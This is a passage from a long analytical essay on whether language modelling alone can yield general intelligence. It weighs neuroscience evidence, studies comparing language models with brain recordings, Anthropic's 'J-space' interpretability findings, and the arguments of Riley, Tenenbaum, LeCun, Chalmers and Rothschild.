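The largest gap is that all the tasks were in text. None required a model to recognise a face or find its way through a building, abilities for which the brain has some of its best-established regions. The sparse coding program developed line detectors and Dobs's networks developed face units because they learned from photographs. A model that learns only from text can develop separate parts for the kinds of problem that people write about, but it has no images from which to learn what a particular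 face looks like.

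## What a model trained on text learns

Predicting the next token sometimes takes more than a command of language, as when the text continues with the answer to a sum. Step 4 of the argument, that a language model reproduces only what the language regions do, is tempting because the task sounds purely linguistic.

### The task and the computation

A text might read: "Mia left the fountain and walked two blocks north, three blocks east and two blocks south. To get back, she had to walk three blocks". The next word should be "west", but grammar and the general topic of walking through a town allow any of the four compass directions. To choose reliably, a model needs to keep track of something like Mia's position. With the fountain at (0, 0) and east and north as positive, she is at (0, 2) after the first stretch, (3, 2) after the second and (3, 0) after the third, so the fountain is three blocks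 to the west.

A model that gave each direction a probability of 0.25 would add 1.39 to its training error at this word. A model that worked out the position and gave "west" a probability of 0.97 would add 0.03. If one token in a million depends on a calculation like this, the reduction in error averages about 0.0000014 per token, far less than a model gains from learning which nouns take an "s". Training should therefore teach the common patterns of language first. But a trillion tokens would include a million such cases, and once a model has learned the common patterns, the rare ones make up a larger share of the remaining error.

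A correct prediction doesn't show how the model reached it. In Mia's case, a model could also get the answer by finding the earlier phrase with the same number, "three blocks east", and giving the opposite direction. This crude rule fails if she walks four blocks east and one block west, because no earlier phrase contains "three". A model that gets many different walks right probably isn't using that rule, but researchers have to look inside the network to find out what it does instead.

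Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, argue that next-token prediction pushes models to learn more than surface patterns because text has structure at many levels. Different words follow "cold", for instance, in a weather report, a description of someone's personality and a list of flu symptoms. The researchers add that a network can use such a pattern without storing it in a form people can easily interpret.

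### Formal and functional competence

The distinction Musser used between two kinds of linguistic competence comes from *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), by Mahowald, Ivanova, Blank, Kanwisher, Tenenbaum and Fedorenko.

Formal competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. English speakers continue "The dogs in my bedroom" with "are", even though the singular "bedroom" is closer to the verb. They also accept "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days".

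Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge and social skill. To say "You're 15, you can't go to a bar", a speaker has to know the relevant law and make a small deduction, as well as know the grammar.

Mahowald and colleagues wanted to prevent two mistakes. People tend to assume that a fluent system must also think well, and critics tend to assume that a system that reasons badly must be a poor model of language. They judged that the models of the time had nearly reached human level in formal competence in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. Models often failed, or did worse than people, at formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a described situation, and understanding other people. Extra training text greatly improved formal competence but improved functional competence less consistently. Developers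 had therefore begun to train models on people's ratings of their answers and to connect them to separate tools.

The judgement about reasoning is the most outdated. Nastase and colleagues report that models now match or exceed people on tasks that include comprehension and reasoning, and the models that Han and colleagues studied correctly answered most of the physical and social problems they were given. Input length is also mostly no longer an obstacle to following a long story. GPT-2 could take in 1,024 tokens at a time, while current models can take in hundreds of thousands or even millions. But a model that has the whole story available may still lose track of who is where.

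Mahowald and colleagues' explanation has held up better than their list of the models' failings. They argued that next-word prediction can produce formal competence but won't necessarily produce functional competence. Today's leading models don't refute this, because developers also train them on human preferences and on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The paper accepts that models "acquire a variety of non-linguistic capacities", because people convey so much of their knowledge and reasoning through language. It therefore doesn't endorse step 4 in its strict form. Kanwisher was blunter, telling Musser that language models are "language processors".

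### The match with the language network during training

Models trained only to predict text provide a cleaner test of step 4. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used eight models from the Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. Pythia's developers saved copies of each model at many points during its training on about 300 billion tokens. The researchers compared 34 copies of each model with five sets of brain recordings, as follows.

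1. People read or listen to a text, and the model processes the same text.
2. The researchers choose the 128 units in the model that best distinguish sentences from non-words, as a localiser does in the brain.
3. They fit a weighted sum of those units to the activity at each recorded point in the language network.
4. They test the fit on stories or topics that they did not use in step 3.
5. They divide the resulting correlation by the correlation they would get by predicting one person's activity from other people's.

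For example, if a model's correlation is 0.2 and other people's brains reach 0.4, the model's score is 0.5. The scores changed similarly during training in models of very different sizes.

| Tokens processed | Match with the language network | Formal competence | Functional competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About half the trained level | Above chance | At chance |
| 128 million | Still about the same | Low | Low |
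| 2 to 8 billion | Peaks | Levels off at about 4 billion | Still developing |
| 300 billion | Level or slightly lower | Level | Still improving |

The match followed formal competence significantly more closely than functional competence. If a language model learned only what the language regions do, it should have little left to learn once it stops becoming more like them. But the Pythia models kept improving at science questions, everyday social situations and practical physical problems long after that point. This is strong evidence against the strict form of step 4, because the improvement could only have come from text prediction.

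The models also became less like people in another way as training continued. Early on, the words a model predicted poorly tended to be the ones that 180 volunteers read slowly. This relationship weakened as the models became better than people at predicting the next word.

However, the match with the brain is a rough measure. Networks with random weights reached about half the trained score, apparently because combining information from several words is enough to predict some brain activity. Averaging the words in a passage worked better than using the last word alone. Trained models also scored about twice as high when the fitting and test data shared topics as when the test topics were new.

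Two later studies also connect the match with formal competence. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that during training, models come to predict activity on the left side of the brain better than on the right, and that this asymmetry develops along with formal rather than functional competence. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), researchers altered models to weaken their match with brain recordings while trying to preserve their ability to predict text. The altered models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that kept the match.

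It is less clear whether bigger models match the brain better. Nastase and colleagues cite studies in which they do. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025), Raugel, Rapin and colleagues studied 17 models alongside the brain signals of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that size did not reliably predict the match when every model contributed the same number of units. A bigger model has more units to fit to the recordings, which may explain part of its advantage in other studies.

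### Who did what to whom

A model could go beyond the language regions in some ways and still fall short in others. Working out who did what to whom is a good test, because it is a basic part of understanding a sentence, and S.A. and G.S. lost this ability along with their grammar.

In *When word order matters* (2025, revised 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. (The first author is James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) The sentences came in six sets that reused the same words in different roles. One set included "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and sentences that swapped the people and things involved. They measured how similar each pair of sentences was in the brain's language network and in several computer models, then correlated the two sets of similarities. They also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the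 sentences were in meaning. The table gives the results for pairs within a set.

| Method of representing a sentence | Correlation with the language network | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Diagram of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

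A negative correlation means that the pairs a model represents as most alike tend to be less alike in the brain. The transformers did better than a method that ignores word order, but they represented sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Methods that explicitly mark roles matched the brain better.

Even the best correlation with the brain patterns was only 0.070, and people's own ratings had almost no correlation with them. If people's judgements of meaning don't match the scans, a model's failure to match the scans is weak evidence that it misrepresents meaning. The best method also relied on GPT-4 to identify the role of each word. When the researchers had GPT-4 rate the sentences' similarity directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any other method they tried. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers can represent roles, and conclude only that they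 don't build them into an overall representation of the sentence as the brain does. A reviewer of the first version of *When word order matters* suggested that the correlation might instead be low because transformers' representations include many other aspects of meaning and context.

In *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked inside four models trained only to predict words, the largest with 8 billion weights. The researchers compared sentences such as these:

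- The lawyer saved the author.
- The author was saved by the lawyer.
- The author saved the lawyer.

The first two sentences describe the same event, while the first and third share a grammatical form. The models' overall representations were more alike for the pair with the same form than for the pair with the same meaning. But some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from other words, tracked the roles well regardless of grammatical form. So the models can extract the roles, but the roles have little influence on how the models represent the whole sentence.

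These results challenge step 4 in the opposite way to the Pythia study, because the models seem to do part of the language regions' own work differently from the brain, even when their answers are right.

### Models specialised by cognitive domain

AlKhamissi's group compared models mainly with the language network, so their results don't show whether a text-trained model also comes to resemble other brain regions. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*. They made six specialised "experts" from each of three language models, for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content and for reasoning. They did this by instructing the model to concentrate on a domain or by training it further on text from that domain. Using three sets of brain scans from a total of 62 people, they compared how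 well the six experts predicted activity in each domain's brain regions.

If specialisation made no difference, the matching expert would rank 3.5 out of six on average. Two methods, three models and three sets of scans gave 18 combinations to test. The matching experts ranked better than chance in all 18, and significantly so in 12.

The effect was small. The strongest result, an average rank of 1.94, came from the smallest set of scans, which covered three people. For the same model and method in the largest set, which covered 49 people, the average rank was 3.08, and the matching expert's correlation with brain activity was only about 0.0004 higher than that of the others. Specialisation also barely changed accuracy across the whole brain.

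The researchers checked that not just any change to a model would produce the pattern. Instructions to be an expert on zebra stripes or typewriter repair did not produce it, and neither did training on pirate English. Relevant instructions worked about as well as further training, even though an instruction changes none of a model's weights. Sourati's group therefore thinks that text-trained models already represent these domains and that an instruction brings out those representations.

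A model could predict activity in brain regions that handle space without being able to find a route. Those regions may respond when a story mentions a journey, so the model might only need to mark the topic as spatial. Lists of words from each domain, with no instruction, were less effective in seven of nine comparisons, so vocabulary probably doesn't fully explain the results. But the spatial results depended heavily on the method. The spatial expert matched its regions well when the researchers used an instruction, and only at chance after further training on spatial text. The study is modest evidence that models represent more than the language network does, and weaker evidence that they reason about space.

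### Anthropic's "J-space"

To keep track of Mia's position, a model would need to work out intermediate results that the text doesn't state. In July 2026 Anthropic reported finding unstated steps of this kind in its Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) described a small workspace for handling ideas without putting them into words. Huxiu's *MIT重磅发现：思维无需语言，AI该换脑了* (2026), a Chinese article about the MIT logic study, went further, calling the workspace an internal reasoning process unrelated to language. The original paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, doesn't support that description.

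The name "J-space" is Anthropic's own and refers to the Jacobian, a table of slopes. For every token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers looked for a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction is a slope, as in attribution patching, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over token positions and 1,000 texts. The model's output weights then turn the result into a score for each word. Averaging over many texts picks out patterns that generally lead towards a word, instead of patterns that happened to do so once.

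In one test, Claude had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Any number would be grammatical, but the right one depends on an animal that the sentence doesn't name. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the model's layers, and Claude answered 8. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the intermediate step helped produce the answer.

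In another test, the researchers showed Claude eight passages and replaced the pattern for each passage's language with the pattern for a different language. When they replaced the Spanish pattern with the French one, Claude called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

They also removed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every token across a range of layers. The model could still judge grammar, classify the mood of a text and find an answer in a passage almost as well as before. When they removed the patterns over the widest range of layers, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to near zero. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

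Han and colleagues disabled language neurons and found that performance on other kinds of problem barely changed. When Anthropic removed the J-space, grammar survived but multi-step reasoning failed. Together these results resemble a double dissociation, but they come from different models and methods, and removing the J-space also badly damaged translation and sonnet writing, which are linguistic tasks. Anthropic's results therefore separate routine from more flexible processing, rather than language from everything else.

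Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the workspace as "built almost entirely out of words", the opposite of Huxiu's account. The method partly explains this finding, because it can detect only patterns associated with single tokens. It would miss a wordless workspace, which might also exist.

The finding is also imperfect evidence about learning from text, because the Claude models can process images and have had much training beyond prediction. Anthropic reports that the J-space already exists after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict tokens, so the later training probably didn't create it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious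 global workspace* (2026), they point out that nothing in the network's initial design or training explicitly required such a workspace. They think it appeared because it is useful for flexible planning.

### Colour, space and physical objects

Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued about whether a system can learn what words mean from other words alone. Xie and Alanwar cite Stevan Harnad, who compared this to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. They think text contains the relations between concepts but not the sensory experience behind them. A model can therefore learn that orange is closer to red than to blue without receiving a signal from an orange object.

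Experiments on colour support the first half of this claim. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the way text-trained models represented colour words partly matched how similar the colours look to people. Xie and Alanwar cite later work in which models divided the range of colours about as efficiently as human languages do. They also cite evidence that models recover people's categories but lose many of the finer distinctions within them.

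People born blind, who also learn what things look like without seeing them, largely agree with sighted people about the appearance of animals, but disagree most about colour. This may be partly because writers have less reason to mention the colour of a yellow banana than that of a green one.

The best-known evidence about space comes from a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They showed that a weighted sum of activity in Llama 2 models, which learned from text, could estimate the latitude and longitude of named places. Nobody had given the models a map, but people often write about which towns are near each other and which countries they belong to. Reading out a position doesn't prove that the model uses it to plan a route, just as finding a pattern in a brain scan doesn't prove that the brain uses it.

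A model also learns a good deal about physical objects from text. It can learn from written instructions, for example, that a sieve won't hold water. The Pythia models kept improving on a test that involves choosing which of two methods would work for an everyday practical task. But such tests require only a choice between descriptions, and a model could pass them all without being able to tell by looking whether a particular stack of plates is about to fall.

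The shortfall is clearest for the senses and movement. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues, including Nastase, compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several language models. The models' ratings were close to people's on qualities such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is, less close on how strongly people experience something through each sense, and least close on which parts of the body they use to act on it. Models that had also learned from images matched people more closely on visual qualities, which suggests that part of the gap comes from the training data rather than the way the networks learn.

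A model that learns only from text misses much of what people never write down. For example, recipe writers tell readers to knead dough until it feels elastic, but rarely describe how hard to press, because readers learn that with their hands. This limit differs from the one in step 4, because people do write about sums, routes, motives and falling plates, all of which involve brain regions outside the language network.

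## Whether the argument from the brain applies to machines

Step 5 of the argument is that general intelligence needs capacities beyond those of the language regions, and step 6 is the conclusion that language modelling alone cannot produce it. A model can learn a good deal about routes, motives and falling plates from text, so a defender of step 6 has to show that text leaves out something essential that more text would never supply. Benjamin Riley, Joshua Tenenbaum and the computer scientist Yann LeCun all doubt that language is enough, but for different reasons and with different degrees of confidence.

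### Riley's essay

The Verge published Riley's essay in November 2025. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a critical reply by the blogger rollofthedice2, reports that LeCun and the psychologist Alison Gopnik praised the essay and that a US federal court cited it within days. Riley's reasoning has six parts.

- Chatbots are essentially models of language, which find correlations between tokens and predict what comes next.
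- Human thinking is largely independent of language. Brain scans show separate networks for the two, people with severe aphasia can still reason, and babies explore the world before they can talk.
- Language is a tool for sharing thoughts. It improves thinking but does not create it.
- Language models therefore copy the communicative function of language, not thinking itself.
- A machine might become intelligent in its own way, as chess programs became good at chess. But there is no obvious reason to expect this from training on text, because people know things, such as how to ride a bicycle, that they cannot easily put into words.
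- Even a machine with every human ability would only rework what people already know. Scientific revolutions begin with dissatisfaction with existing ideas, and a machine has no reason to be dissatisfied.

The evidence from patients and scans supports the second point fairly well, but the fourth does not follow from it. Riley argues for the fourth by saying that a person without language can still reason, fall in love and move about, but if you take language away from a language model, "you are left with literally nothing at all". As rollofthedice2 replies, taking neural activity away from a brain leaves nothing either.

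The contrast also uses "language" in two senses. A person with aphasia has lost the use of the language network. The nearest equivalent in a model is disabling its language neurons. When Han and colleagues did that, a model could still explain, in faulty grammar, what heat does to a rubber band. Removing everything a model learned from text is more like removing everything a person has ever experienced.

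Riley's point about bicycles is better. In a follow-up post he connects it to the philosopher Michael Polanyi's "tacit knowledge", the things people can do but cannot easily explain. rollofthedice2 answers that a detailed enough description would let a reader infer what riding a bicycle involves. That may be true, but the reader probably still couldn't ride one. But plenty of intelligent people cannot ride a bicycle either, so Riley needs an example of tacit knowledge that general intelligence requires.

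The last point sets a higher standard than general intelligence, since hardly anyone has started a scientific revolution. It also assumes that reworking old ideas cannot produce new ones. Einstein drew heavily on Mach, Maxwell, Lorentz and Poincaré, as rollofthedice2 points out.

Futurism reported on the essay under the headline *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent*, which is a stronger claim than Riley made. Riley wrote that there is little reason to believe that better models of language will match human intelligence. That reasonably puts the burden of proof on the AI companies, but it is a weaker claim than step 6.

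### Tenenbaum's alternative

Tenenbaum is even more cautious. He calls scaling up language models "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars", but doubts that it is the best way to understand the brain or to build a machine with human-like intelligence.

One of his reasons is that the ability to reason about the world develops before language. A mouse has a brain about a thousand times smaller than a person's and no language, yet it can work out how to move and handle objects to get what it wants. Children can also reason about objects and people before they talk. On this view, brains start out able to build models of the world, and language later makes those models far more powerful. The AI industry has instead tried starting with language, hoping that the rest will emerge.

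Another reason is that the models' abilities are uneven. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high school students on a difficult mathematics contest but could not play noughts and crosses successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on a contest for eight- to ten-year-olds. People rarely combine such strengths and weaknesses, so the models had probably reached their results in a different way than people do. But uneven progress doesn't show that the gaps are permanent.

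In *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023), Tenenbaum and others propose an alternative in which a language model only translates sentences into a probabilistic program, and a separate procedure does the reasoning. The program is code that describes how a situation could have come about and how likely each possibility is.

Suppose someone says that Sam beat Kay in a rowing race and asks how strong Sam is. The language model might write a program in which each rower is weak, average or strong with equal probability, the stronger rower wins, and equally strong rowers each win half the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each strength $s$:

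$$P(s \mid \text{win}) = \frac{P(\text{win} \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(\text{win} \mid s')\,P(s')}$$

If Sam is weak, he can win only when Kay is weak too, and then only half the time, so his chance of winning is 1/6. It is 1/2 if he is average and 5/6 if he is strong. If the speaker then adds that Kay had a stomach virus, and the language model writes a rule that lowers her strength by one level, Sam's chances become 1/2, 5/6 and 1.

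| Sam's strength | Before the race | After he wins | After he wins against an ill Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 33% | 11% | 21% |
| Average | 33% | 33% | 36% |
| Strong | 33% | 56% | 43% |

Beating an ill opponent is weaker evidence of strength, and the program reaches that conclusion without any training on races.

Tenenbaum describes tests of both parts of this idea. Peter Battaglia and Jessica Hamrick had earlier built a model that predicts whether a tower of blocks will fall by running many short simulations of it, like those in a video game. Its predictions closely matched people's judgements. Cedegao Zhang and others then described tables of red and yellow blocks in words and asked whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned each description into a simulation, and the results predicted people's answers almost as well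 as when people and the model worked from pictures.

In a newer prototype, the language model also suggests which facts matter, and the system builds a small program for each situation. In one test, people invented complications for a sports match, such as a sleepless night or an energy drink. The prototype's judgements were closer to people's than those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

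These tests measure how closely a system agrees with people. That is the right measure for a theory of the mind, but a machine could reason well without reasoning the way people do. Tenenbaum calls the results preliminary and acknowledges that scientists wrote at least part of the code in every domain where such models predict people well.

The newer prototype also fits badly with step 4. Its language model produces, for instance, the idea that stronger athletes tend to try harder, which is knowledge about people, learned largely from text, and not just grammar. The prototype is a hybrid, so it is compatible with step 6, but it does not show that the parts other than the language model are indispensable.

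### LeCun's case against text

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, goes further than Tenenbaum. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a start-up, AMI. On 30 November 2026, a Chinese news report, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (新浪网, 2026), said he still believed that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

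LeCun's reasons come more from engineering than from neuroscience. He sets them out in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google.

A language model can predict the next token by giving a probability to every possible one, because the list of tokens is finite. With 50,000 tokens, specifying one takes at most 15.6 bits of information. Specifying a small greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, takes up to 80,000 bits. Most possible pictures of this size would be meaningless noise, but a film still contains far too much detail for a network to predict all of it.

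LeCun's solution is to predict a summary of the film instead of the film itself. His method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, can be written in simplified form as

$$L = \lVert g(f(x)) - f(y) \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the first part of a film and $y$ is the next part. The network $f$ turns each part into a short list of numbers, and $g$ predicts the second list from the first. If a ball rolls past a tree, $f$ can keep the ball's position and leave out the fluttering leaves. The main danger is that $f$ produces the same numbers for every film, which makes the error $L$ zero even though the network has learned nothing.

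LeCun's second reason is that an intelligent system needs to plan. A world model predicts the state that would follow from the current state and a possible action, so a system can search for actions that lead to a goal. He says a pure language model doesn't do this kind of search. Some systems generate many answers and use another network to pick the best, but LeCun considers them "no longer pure LLMs". His third reason is that developers correct a model's answers by training it on examples from experts, and no set of examples can cover every unusual question.

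Films are hard to predict, which explains why a method that works for text does not transfer easily to video, but this doesn't show that text lacks the information a general intelligence needs. The point about planning is more relevant, but whether a network learns to plan internally has to be tested, and Anthropic has found unstated intermediate steps in its Claude models. The third point is about reliability, and training on problems with checkable answers needs fewer experts.

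*Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) also reports published experiments by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, who conclude that a small model with the right training data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. This is a good reason to expect better data to save a lot of computing power. But an inefficient method can still work, so the result supports LeCun's choice of research more than it supports the word "never".

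LeCun also weakens the case for using the human brain as a guide, as step 5 does. In his conversation with Manyika, he says human intelligence is "not general at all", because evolution specialised it for survival.

### From a divided brain to a machine

Riley's argument needs an unstated premise, roughly that if the brain does a job outside its language regions, a machine cannot learn that job from language. Without this premise, the evidence from scans and patients doesn't support any conclusion about machines.

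The premise confuses where the brain processes information with where that information can be found. The regions that respond to rooms are separate from the language network, yet someone who reads a careful description of a house can draw its floor plan. rollofthedice2 makes the same distinction between neural and informational separation. In the summary of a talk at Applied ML Days, a machine learning conference, whether language is sufficient for thinking is likewise a separate question that the brain evidence leaves open.

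Philosophers raise a more general objection, known as multiple realisation, that quite different mechanisms can produce the same ability. A submerged submarine can track its position by adding up its own movements, as a gerbil does in the dark, but it has no grid cells. Chess programs beat the best players without anything like a human player's brain. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski compares the arrival of chatbots to that of an alien that can talk to us "in an eerily human way", and asks what sort of intelligence they have if it isn't human.

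Multiple realisation shows that a machine does not have to copy the brain to be intelligent, but not that predicting text is another way to produce intelligence. Similarly, a submarine can navigate only because engineers gave it the right instruments.

A defender of step 6 can reply that brains are the only design known to produce general intelligence. According to rollofthedice2, Riley makes a version of this reply in his follow-up post. He argues that the human brain is the best standard available because intelligence is a vague concept, and that it would be odd to ignore the brain when artificial networks began as attempts to imitate it.

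This is a good reason to study brains when a machine fails at something, and perhaps to invest in designs like Tenenbaum's, but it is weak evidence that other designs cannot work. For centuries brains were also the only things that could play chess, and now computers can too. The reply also leaves open which features of the brain matter. Brains run on glucose and take years to mature, and nobody thinks a machine must do the same. The important feature may be having separate parts for separate jobs, but Han and colleagues found that language models develop something like that by themselves.

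The patients raise a different problem, for step 5. G.G. could not recognise faces. The taxi driver in Takahashi's study lost his sense of direction. C.K. could not recognise a cup of coffee by sight, but he finished a master's degree. People born blind never use their eyes. All of these people clearly have general intelligence. The cases that show the brain's abilities are separate therefore also show that a person can lack any one of several of them and still be generally intelligent.

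One way to rescue step 5 is to say that general intelligence needs most of these capacities, though not any particular one. Another is to say that a mind needs them while it is developing. C.K. had seen objects for years before his accident, and people born blind learn about space through touch, hearing and movement. Both versions are plausible for people, but neither shows that a machine must develop in the same way.

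Reasoning is the exception, since damage to the multiple demand network lowers people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Step 5 is therefore most convincing about reasoning. But people also write down a great deal of their reasoning, which counts against step 6.

### Whether thinking requires senses

Language models may lack contact with the world rather than any one capacity. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024) states this argument in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*: language models lack senses, and genuine thought requires senses, so language models do not genuinely think.

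Chalmers rejects the second premise by imagining a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or mental images. Such a being could judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. This involves no obvious contradiction, and Chalmers argues that what is conceivable is possible unless something specific rules it out.

Thinking without senses might be impossible because of a hidden fact about what thinking is. Scientists might discover that thinking always involves sensing, just as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Chalmers considers theories that tie thought to perception, the body, action or the environment. In each case he finds good support for a weak version, in which some thoughts depend on these things, but not for a strong version, in which all thoughts do. If a machine lacked what thinking turned out to require but did everything that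 thinking does, he would still treat it as the equal of a thinker.

A pure thinker could not fully grasp what red, pain or dancing is like, and it might understand space only as mathematics. Language would help a great deal. A being that received enough sentences about Barack Obama could think about him, because the people who wrote those sentences had some connection to him. In the same way, most people can think about historical figures they have never met.

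Chalmers argues that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought in language models, but he does not argue that they think. Humans may be different, since he considers it very likely that a person born without any senses, including those of the body, would never learn to think. His argument also concerns thought, and general intelligence may require more than that, such as the ability to tidy a kitchen, which a pure thinker would lack even though it could prove theorems.

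*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) accepts that a system can learn to predict language without grounding, but argues that motivation and an understanding of causes require some connection to an environment. A software agent could get that connection without a body, by acting in a digital environment and observing the results. If this is right, step 6 is true of a model that only reads, but the remedy may be much simpler than copying the brain's regions for faces and places.

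Chalmers also asks whether senses improve thinking about things unrelated to the senses. OpenAI gave law school exams and other standardised tests to two versions of GPT-4, one that took only text and one that also took images, and their scores were usually equal or very close. Chalmers predicts that any small advantage from images would disappear in a powerful enough model if the text-only version received the same information in words. However, his prediction is about written tests, where images are least likely to matter.

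### Language as a shortcut to general reasoning

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, reverses Riley's argument. He points out that the only AI systems that reason well across many subjects are those trained extensively on language. Networks without this training have learned to recognise faces and play Go, but each is good at only a narrow range of tasks.

Rothschild anticipates the objection that a language model has mastered only language. He imagines a fluent idiot, a system that writes perfect English but makes no sense. When asked why American states have different birds as mascots, it replies that birds build nests in many states. Such a system would have what Mahowald and colleagues call formal competence and little else. Language models are not much like this system, although Step 4 implies that they should be.

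In a modest example, Rothschild asked GPT-4o what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. The answer was that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off. Rothschild considers this cogent, although it omits that a roll standing on its end would probably stay put.

His explanation is that language leaves out most of what doesn't matter. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a poor video call, takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's coat and the weather, but someone who wants to know whether they can cycle home needs only the sentence. A network that learns from video has to discover which details matter before it can reason about them, whereas people have already selected those details in the text that a language network learns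 from.

LeCun and Rothschild therefore agree that video contains too much detail to predict directly, and so a system should reason with something more abstract. LeCun wants networks to learn their own abstractions from video, while Rothschild thinks language already provides a very good set. They disagree about what the abstractions in language leave out. These probably omit very little of what a system needs to work out who stole a bicycle, but they omit a great deal of what it needs to ride one.

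Rothschild says that a system with no language training would prove him wrong if, for example, it continued videos in ways that require an understanding of causes, numbers and people's aims, or learned new video games as quickly as people do. His argument is still vulnerable to the reply that companies have spent far more on language models than on anything else. He answers that video is also plentiful and that many researchers have worked on predicting it.

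Even if Rothschild is right, he has shown that language is very useful to a machine, not that language alone is enough. He also accepts that people learn many of their abstractions without words.

### What the leading systems could do by late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release.

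Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but denies that it shows general intelligence, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. This is a fair point about Claude's independence, but it does little to support step 4, because a system with only the skills of the language regions would not have been much use to Alpöge. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

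However, mathematics is a poor test of step 5, because it needs no eyes or hands and is the first thing Chalmers's pure thinker could do. The argument from the brain predicts weakness in seeing, navigating and handling objects. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence.

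LeCun's remark concerns the right kind of ability, but it is hard to weigh as evidence because specialised systems already drive cars, and a general model that cannot drive may lack cameras and practice rather than intelligence.

A study that Tenenbaum describes is more informative. In January 2025 Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues showed that models trained on both text and images could name the colours of stacked blocks in a picture but struggled to match people's judgements about whether the stack would fall. This is the pattern the argument predicts. But the study is nearly two years old, a long time in this field, and the models it tested are older still.

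ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which the player explores small, unfamiliar, game-like environments and has to work out the rules without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

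In March, the result seemed to be good evidence that these systems lacked something basic that people have, but eight months later developers seemed to have mostly closed the gap. Rothschild's 2024 claim that no AI system could learn a new video game as quickly as a person also looks less secure now. His main claim is unaffected, because GPT-6.2 Astra has had extensive training on language.

### Why these results do not settle step 6

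Step 6 is about language modelling alone, but developers also train the leading systems on images and by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. The systems can also use tools, such as programs that run code or check proofs.

"Alone" could mean at least three things.

| Meaning of "alone" | What it excludes |
|---|---|
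| Only text | Training on images, sound or movement |
| Only prediction | Reinforcement learning and training on people's ratings |
| Only the model | Tools, and separate programs that search for the best answer |

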